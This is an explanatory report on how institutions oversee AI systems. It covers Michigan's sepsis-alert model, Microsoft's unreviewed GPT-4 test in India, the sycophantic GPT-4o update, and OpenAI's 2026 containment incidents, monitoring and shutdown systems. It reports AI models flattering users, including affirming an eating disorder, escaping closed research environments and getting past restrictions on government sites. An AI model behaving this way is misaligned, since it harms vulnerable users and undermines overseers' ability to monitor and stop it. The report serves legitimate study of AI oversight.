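Unlike Meta, the University of Michigan's health system (Michigan Medicine) has published unusually full figures on one of its AI systems, partly because some of the people who oversaw it were also researchers. The system was the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which its maker has since revised, and it had two faults. Nurses and an AI committee dealt with one within weeks. The other was already present in the earliest data anyone tested, but nobody found it until researchers studied the model.

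### How the alerts worked

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors often miss them. Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018 as an early warning. The company's record-keeping software covers 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

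The model was a statistical formula that used the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 to 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan doctor and researcher, told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score was meant to be the percentage chance that the patient would develop sepsis in the next six hours. At Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert to staff. The hospital's operations committee chose that threshold from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

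A threshold this low guarantees many false alarms. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, only about six in every 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 would develop sepsis within six hours. A low threshold can be sensible for a deadly condition, but it means staff expect most alerts to be wrong.

### The alerts that nurses noticed

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, Michigan paused the alerts. Nurses had reported far too many, at levels Singh said "felt untenable". In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients with fever and abnormal vital signs now had Covid, whereas before 2020 such patients might well have had a bacterial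 infection. They credit the decision to pause the alerts to the hospital's AI governing committee, which Singh, a co-author of the letter, chaired.

Ward staff noticed the fault because of the number of alerts. The committee recognised that the problem was in the model and had the model switched off. It is unclear how quickly the committee acted, because nobody has published the date of the first complaint, but the whole episode was over less than a month after the first Covid admission.

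The committee's authority to switch off a running system is also less clear than the outcome suggests. Michigan Medicine's current *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* lets the committee endorse or defer AI systems before staff start using them, but does not mention switching them off later. An endorsement needs a unanimous vote of the voting members present, and the committee meets for an hour and a half each month, though it can schedule extra meetings. The committee may have had the power to switch off systems in 2020 under other rules, or the hospital may have taken its advice. An AI committee elsewhere with the same charter and a less persuasive chair might have recommended switching off the alerts without the hospital doing so.

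Other hospitals saw the same surge. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, in the three weeks before and after each system's first Covid case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

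The cancelled operations explain only part of this. If every patient who disappeared had been too healthy to trigger an alert, the hospitals would still have had 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell which from their data. The claim that the alerts were spurious is based on the letter. But the committee could justify a pause without knowing which, because accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward too, and hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections.

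### Dataset shift

In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues treat Michigan's problem as an extreme case of dataset shift, in which a model performs badly because the data it is used on differ from the data it was developed on. Most cases are harder to spot than one caused by a pandemic. They sort the causes into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour.

The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives examples from published research. One model predicted deaths in intensive care well until the hospital changed its data management software, which recorded identical measurements slightly differently. A model for rheumatoid arthritis, developed at a university hospital, was much less accurate at a public hospital that served poorer patients. Staff can also change their behaviour in response to a system, for example by relying on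 it too much.

Under the letter's remedy, clinicians report predictions that clash with their own judgement, and an AI committee monitors accuracy and watches for upcoming changes in software, patients or medical practice. The committee also has to make reporting easy and tell the person who raised a concern what came of it, because a nurse who hears nothing after her first report is less likely to make a second. This hybrid design is close to what happened in April 2020, except that the committee apparently learned of the problem from the nurses and not from its own monitoring.

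### The weakness that researchers found

Michigan had been calculating the scores since at least October 2018. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and others at the university published the first thorough outside test of the model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of the stays.

The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63.

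At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model set off alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Doctors were already treating most of the cases it found. The model gave a useful warning in 183 stays, or one for every 38 patients flagged, by identifying sepsis in a patient who had not received antibiotics in time.

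The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation for the gap between the two sets of figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he thought it answered a question that mattered less to patients, because it measured how well the model predicted the cases that clinicians had recognised.

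An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The company also objected that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, and had chosen a threshold that flagged many patients. The point about the 183 patients is fair, since that is about four a week over ten and a half months. The objection about the threshold is weaker, because Michigan's setting was within Epic's recommended range and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

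Kamran and colleagues later used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020 to show how much the result depends on the test's cutoff time.

| Scores included in the test | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
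| Only those before any sign that clinicians were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, which is the one that matters for an early warning, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of all the patients developed sepsis, so a doctor could learn almost nothing from an alert at that stage. The score seems to have reflected the doctors' own suspicions, since it went up once an order for a blood culture or antibiotics appeared in the record.

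Despite these figures, the alerts may still have been useful in practice. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) reports on a trial in which septic patients got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when their physicians received the alerts. A poor predictor can still help if it prompts a busy doctor to act on a vague suspicion. But that benefit depends on how staff respond, so a hospital can't assume it will get the same result.

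### Why the wards noticed only one fault

In April 2020, nurses could compare the number of alerts with the number a month earlier, without knowing which alerts were right. They had no such comparison for the older fault, because the model had been weak throughout the pre-pandemic period that the researchers tested. Staff expected false alarms, and a nurse who had never worked with a better model would not have thought it odd that seven out of eight alerts were wrong.

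The missed cases were even harder to notice. A doctor who recognises sepsis herself has no reason to check whether the system alerted her. At Michigan, the model missed between five and six cases a day across a large hospital, and no single ward would have had enough of them for staff to notice a pattern. The alerts that came after treatment had begun probably hid the problem further, since they would have looked like confirmation of the doctor's diagnosis.

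Hospitals' ordinary safety reporting doesn't help much either. Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that it relies on clinicians, patients and families to notice problems, and that AI risks are hard to detect this way. For example, a patient's family may know that treatment came late without knowing that the sepsis score was 5 when it should have been 12.

To find this kind of fault, somebody has to define sepsis, identify every case, including those without an alert, and compare the cases with the scores from before treatment. Michigan had about 240 cases of sepsis a month, so one month's cases would have been enough to estimate the AUROC to within roughly 0.04 either way and rule out even the lowest figure Epic had reported. A small hospital with ten cases a month would need about two years to collect as many, so it has good reason to pool data with others.

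Michigan's current charter lets the committee run a new model in the background for six months, with its scores hidden from staff, before deciding whether to use it. Such a test would have exposed the weak performance before the first alert if the testers had used a sensible definition of sepsis and stopped counting scores early enough.

The researchers' discovery therefore doesn't count as a catch by Michigan's review process. They worked inside the institution, and one headed its AI committee, but they published their results more than two and a half years after the scoring began. The pandemic fault is a better candidate for a catch, though it is unknown whether the excess alerts harmed anyone before the pause.

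### Finding the weakness did not stop the alerts

The pause was temporary. When the study of 24 hospitals appeared in November 2021, Singh was again describing the alert threshold in the present tense. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan used the first version of the model to alert staff until it adopted the second. Their data on the second version at Michigan start in November 2024.

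The fault that nurses noticed led to a shutdown within weeks, but Michigan apparently kept the model running for about three years after researchers documented its weakness in a leading journal, even though the chair of the AI committee had co-written the paper. Michigan may have had good reasons. International guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis, the alternatives were not obviously better, and the 183 useful warnings would have been hard to give up. But no published record shows who weighed these reasons or who was responsible for the decision. Excess alerts also create a problem that somebody has to solve immediately, whereas a model that adds little can stay in use indefinitely without anyone complaining.

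Like Michigan, many other healthcare organisations kept using the first version. Epic told the 2026 study's researchers that more than 100 were still using it in August 2025, four years after the critical validation.

### The revised model

Epic released the second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version uses a more flexible method that combines many decision trees. Epic also replaced the old definition of sepsis with a standard clinical one, and each hospital trains the model on data from its own patients.

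The new version predicts sepsis much better. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, and the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. The new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, so it no longer seems to depend on the doctors' suspicions. Some of the criticism of the first version evidently led to improvements, but the researchers did not measure whether more patients survived.

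False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and Michigan had the lowest figure. Michigan also had the most patients who became septic before the model could give a reliable score. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and this excluded 30% of Michigan's cases.

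The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, while Emory's staff would have received many more alerts with Michigan's. A hospital has to set the threshold with its own data, even when another hospital has tested the same model carefully.

### How many hospitals test AI on their own patients

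Many hospitals don't test their predictive models locally. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a US survey in which 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Rural hospitals and those in poorer areas tested less. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also calls limited local evaluation a notable gap.

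The hospitals that test least don't necessarily have the worst models. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals. The model's first version did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. It may have worked better in a quiet rural hospital than at Michigan, but a hospital would have to test it to know.

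Even the 61% may be too reassuring, because having local tests, like having security tools, is weak evidence that they work. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which draws on answers to similar questions, counts a hospital as testing for accuracy if it has tested most or all of its predictive models, so the sepsis model could be one it hasn't tested. The result of a test also depends on the method. A Michigan analyst who tested the first version on all its scores until discharge would have found an AUROC of 0.87, higher than Epic itself claimed, and could honestly have reported that the model had passed a local test.

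These percentages don't show who does the testing or who has to act on a bad result. The four health-sector boards in Hadley's study are too few to settle that question. At Michigan, the committee endorses a proposal only if it has an executive sponsor and a technical owner, so a later critic at least has someone to contact.

### When an approved system takes on a different job

Even if the alert had passed a test before launch, it would have needed further review. Erpenbach argues in *Board Oversight of AI*, published on the University of Oxford's law blog in July 2026, that a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register after its job has quietly changed to one the original review did not cover. A supplier may update the model, a department may start using a tool that summarises documents to rank them, or staff may defer to a system so routinely that its advice becomes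 the decision.

Erpenbach proposes "functional continuity review", a periodic check that a system still influences the same decision, at the same level of risk, that reviewers approved. A model update, a new supplier or a new connection to other software could each reopen the approval. She argues for this without case studies or data on how often approvals lapse in this way.

The sepsis alert fits the argument quite well. In early 2020 the software stayed the same, but an alert meant to find bacterial sepsis began going off for patients with a viral disease, and the staff's planned response no longer suited many of them. A check for changes to the model would have found nothing. The alert began as an extra warning, and staff may then have gradually come to feel unable to switch it off. The 2026 researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but could not because the hospitals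 depended on the alerts for clinical care.

The weak point of Erpenbach's proposal is the trigger. A new supplier is easy to notice, but reliance on a system grows gradually and nobody reports it. A hospital could check its records for how often doctors order sepsis tests before any alert and how often only afterwards. If doctors ordered tests before an alert less often each year, staff might be waiting for the alert, and a model that the hospital had approved as a backup would need a much stricter evaluation.

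## Launch decisions at OpenAI and Microsoft

Michigan's AI committee had to deal with a system that was already running. Two cases involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, concern the earlier decision whether to let people use a model. In the first, OpenAI's partner Microsoft reportedly tested an unreleased model on the public without asking the board that should have reviewed it. In the second, OpenAI released an update even though some of its own testers sensed that something was wrong with it.

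### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and uses its models in products such as the Bing search engine. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. They had set up its processes in 2021, before any law required them to. They agreed on capability thresholds, and the board would review any model that reached one before it was first released or later used in a product. The review included assessing the model's capabilities. The board was a dedicated review body, but an unusual one because it covered two companies with separate managers and products.

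In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Madhyamam Online summarises in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. They reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without users' knowledge, months before the model's public release. According to the investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

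The public learned of this from journalists. Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by two former OpenAI executives, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. A Windows Central article on why OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 also relays a report that Altman did not share information about the test, and notes that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

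Microsoft's 2023 statement lists GPT-4 among several models that had been through the joint review. This is consistent with the journalists' account, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its public release in March 2023 and still have been left out of a trial the year before. A list of reviewed models doesn't establish that the review came before any member of the public used the model, though a reader in 2023 would reasonably have assumed that it did.

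If the investigation is right, the board's expertise made no difference because nobody gave the board a chance to use it. There are at least two plausible reasons. Somebody at Microsoft may have considered a limited trial an experiment rather than a release, just as the insurer's project manager might honestly call his chatbot a search tool. Or the product team may have known that the rule applied and gone ahead anyway. A clearer definition of a release would solve the first problem, but the second requires the authority to stop a launch, and OpenAI's advice evidently did not bind Microsoft.

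A technical lock, like those companies already use to protect payments, would deal with both. If the software that connects a model to a public product won't run without a recorded approval, a team can't skip the board by mistake and can skip it on purpose only by breaking a control, which leaves a trace.

The case is weak evidence about how well the board found faults. The board might have approved the trial, with or without conditions. It might also have caught serious problems in the models it did review, but neither company has published a count of such problems.

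### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's second case involved a process much closer to integrated review, in which the people who prepare a model for release also run the checks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model single-mindedly pursues human approval, often through excessive flattery or agreement.

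ChatGPT's flattery could be harmful as well as embarrassing. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an experiment, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and received them.

OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about what each check found.

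| Check | What it examined | Result in April 2025 | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | None of them specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model behaves in long hands-on use | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | The concern was subjective, and nobody had named sycophancy |
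| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No warning mentioned | Personality was not a safety issue that could block a launch |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it | The company took this as a reason to launch |

The fault came from training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI has it answer sample questions and scores the answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The model is then trained to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes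 that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This helps to explain why the trial with users was such a poor safeguard. Users tend to reward agreement, so the new training signal favoured agreeable answers, and the trial then relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A good result confirmed that the training had worked, but gave little evidence of whether the model had become worse in other ways.

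Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few users. If 99 people enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and one person hears that she is right to stop taking her medicine, the average rating may well go up. The trial was also too short to show how constant flattery affects someone over months. In its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

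### The testers' warning

Before a launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to the new model to find problems that automated tests and user trials miss. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". In April 2025 they more or less caught such a problem. Some testers reported that something was off, though they were more worried about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy.

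OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' unease was reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, mainly because users in the trial had responded well, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

By the banks' standard for effective challenge, the testers had the competence but not the influence. Their role was to give their impressions, which were vague and were weighed against favourable numbers from thousands of measurements. OpenAI does not say who made the decision or whether any tester recommended a delay.

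Hindsight makes it easy to judge this decision too harshly. Suppose the testers had felt uneasy about 20 of the previous 50 updates and only two of those 20 had turned out badly. Blocking every update they disliked would have held up 18 good ones to stop two bad ones. OpenAI has not published the real figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the April warning stood out from earlier ones.

A less disruptive option than blocking the update was to spend another day finding out what had bothered the testers. The company could have given the model the same mediocre business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's, and compared the praise. A large difference would have backed up the testers' feeling with a measurement, which managers would have found much harder to set aside.

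Sycophancy was also a known risk. Staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Research teams were studying related issues, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not become part of the release process. This looks like an ownership gap, in which no one had the job of testing for sycophancy before a launch.

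Neither account mentions the joint board with Microsoft or OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, the group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of directors oversees the decisions. An update that made ChatGPT more flattering would not obviously have belonged on the group's agenda. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

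### Who noticed after the release

According to OpenAI, staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days after the release finished. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions late that night, which removed much of the unwanted effect, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

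Users had meanwhile been complaining in public. OpenAI's description doesn't separate user feedback from internal signals, so it isn't clear whether its own monitoring would have found the problem without the complaints. Either way, the failure doesn't count towards the catch rate, because it reached the public before the company recognised it.

The response was fast compared with most of the cases so far. JPMorgan took more than three months to find its spreadsheet error, and the Australian lender kept its black-box model for months after a senior committee knew about it. But a fast response offers limited protection when a product has so many users. If only one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users received a dangerous answer, that would still be 50,000 people.

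### OpenAI's promises

The first account promised better training methods, more testing by users before release and evaluations of a wider range of problems. It did not mention the expert testers' unease, which the public learned about from the second account a few days later. The second account also made more specific promises:

- OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.
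- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it addresses the testers' lack of influence. A new test for sycophancy would catch the same fault next time, but a tester whose judgement can block a launch might catch a fault that nobody has a test for. However, the promise leaves open who weighs the testers' judgement and how strong it must be to stop a launch. If the same managers decide under the same pressure to release, they could sincerely follow the new policy and still reach the same decision.

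### What was missing at the moment of decision

In both cases, a useful check existed but had no effect on the launch. The joint board apparently didn't know about the Indian trial, because nobody brought it to the board. The testers had some information but no power to act on it, and the managers who did preferred the evidence that pointed the other way.

The two failures therefore need different remedies. Requiring a recorded approval for every public trial might have stopped Microsoft, but it would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which went through all the usual steps. Better tests for flattery would not have helped in the Microsoft case, because the board never saw the model. The two cases also give little reason to prefer either design, since the dedicated board and the integrated process each failed when someone had to turn a review into a decision.

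OpenAI's release process left enough records for the company to explain within a week what each check had detected, while outsiders studying the Indian trial still rely on interviews and leaked memos four years later. When people bypass a review process, it produces no record, so an audit that samples completed reviews would not find the missing one. The auditor would have to start from a list of everything the public had used and look for launches without a review.

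### The 2026 pauses

By 2026, OpenAI was also worried about what its models might do before launch. In July, models that it was testing for hacking ability got out of a closed research environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an internal service that the models had misused became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day.

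OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a much wider monitoring system. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. In the new system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimated that the system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

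The August rules also put the burden of proof on people who want an activity to continue. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In April 2025, the testers had needed to persuade managers that something was wrong.

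A real incident soon tested the system, when a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September from an environment that should have been closed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

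OpenAI's own monitoring worked well and found the problem much faster than in July. The weak point was stopping the run, and a person knew about the alert for nearly all of the delay. If this was a top-priority alert, the 30-minute rule should have led to a pause within about 45 minutes of the behaviour starting. The run lasted more than three times that long.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers of its network. It would not resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. Condon (2026), in the 26 September Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the halt came just hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on Friday, 25 September. The simplest explanation for the discrepancy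 is that OpenAI paused on 20 September and announced it five days later.

### Review stages and the halt system

On 18 November, OpenAI set out its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next. The table is based on the summary in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
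|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in closed environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own training to behave as intended, filters for dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The same training and filters, plus investigation of misuse after the fact |

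The middle stage, use by staff, is a significant step because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before that, the model has to pass tests of how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Staff use is also a limited trial, and the company re-examines the alerts from this stage before a public release. The trial is probably a good way to find a model that misuses its access. It would be less likely to reveal the fault of April 2025, since engineers asking for help with code are not much like a lonely teenager asking for advice.

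The Safety Advisory Group can check the decision at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI now has a hybrid design, in which central bodies oversee checks that mostly take place within research and release work. Four outside organisations have also worked as assessors inside the company since November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

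Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the nonprofit's control over OpenAI, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had often asked for more information before a final review. This is better evidence that the committee has the authority to stop a launch than an organisation chart would be. It is not clear from the quoted testimony what the committee was worried about, or whether the delays led to any changes.

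OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to stop models that are already running. The system tracks the models running across the company's research computers and can stop their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the shared infrastructure that generates the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If the Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops as well.

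The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene, so the total time to stop a model is:

T = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

For the September incident, T was about 15 minutes for detection plus two and a half hours. If detection took the same time, the decision took 30 minutes and the halt took 35 seconds, T would be about 46 minutes, nearly all for detecting and deciding. A faster switch removes the delay caused by the failed shutdown, but it can't help if the person on duty hesitates or the monitoring misses the problem.

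### Safety cases

OpenAI also wants to base decisions on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptably low. Safety cases come from industries where an accident can kill many people, such as aviation and nuclear power.

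According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts. For the insurer's chatbot, they might look like this:

- **Objectives:** the chatbot gives a wrong answer about cover in fewer than one conversation in 200.
- **Arguments:** it can read only the customer's own policy, and staff will notice within a day if its accuracy falls.
- **Evidence:** results from 2,000 test questions about pairs of similar policies, and a drill in which staff had to spot a planted fault.
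- **Scope:** home insurance customers, and this version of the vendor's model.

The scope would have been useful in several earlier cases. When the vendor changes the model, the safety case no longer applies and someone has to make it again.

A safety case for the GPT-4o update would have required someone to argue that the new version was safe for its users. Good test results would have been poor support for a claim about flattery, because none of the tests measured it. But this gap would have come up only if the safety case's objectives had included flattery. A team that had not thought of that risk could have written a thorough and convincing safety case about hacking and biological weapons, and launched the same update.

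*Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that the easiest way to argue that many systems are safe is to show that they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI is losing that option because it decided on 7 August 2026 that its Astra models might have reached its highest category of hacking ability. A safety argument for those models therefore has to rest on their safeguards or their behaviour, which is harder to prove.

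OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run of this kind continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The danger in the meantime is the one Waldman described in privacy work, that the documents get longer while nobody tests their claims.

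### What company accounts leave out

Nearly everything known about the GPT-4o decision and the September alert comes from OpenAI. Its accounts contain admissions that made the company look bad, which is a reason to take them seriously, but OpenAI still chose which failures to describe and how.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out a voluntary process for disclosing cases in which models behave in unintended ways. It came with six reports from the previous six months. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI also searches for such incidents itself.

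Disclosure can still be slow. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Transluce, an outside AI evaluator, separately reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the Associated Press reported it, and the department found no sign that its site was affected.

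None of these reports gives the number of launches that OpenAI's reviewers have blocked or changed, or the number of false alerts. They also can't include a count of what the monitoring system missed, though planting faults and checking how many it detects would give an estimate. OpenAI already has its strongest models attack its closed research environments to find weaknesses. If it published how many of those attacks succeeded, and how many of the successful ones its monitors detected, outsiders would have their first real measure of how well the system works.

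## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

OpenAI chooses which of its own failures to describe. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies and see records that neither company would publish. The arrangement is meant to combine the independence of a separate reviewer with the daily contact that helps integrated reviewers notice problems.

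### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

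Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can tell readers about the redactions and whether it thinks they were justified.

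According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The pilot OpenAI announced two months later is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls it much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the four evaluators, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot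 with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | About as much as Anthropic's own risk staff | Its own reports, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, with confidential information redacted |
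| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings, with confidential information redacted |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Results for released models only, with redactions |
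| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals | Some lessons; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

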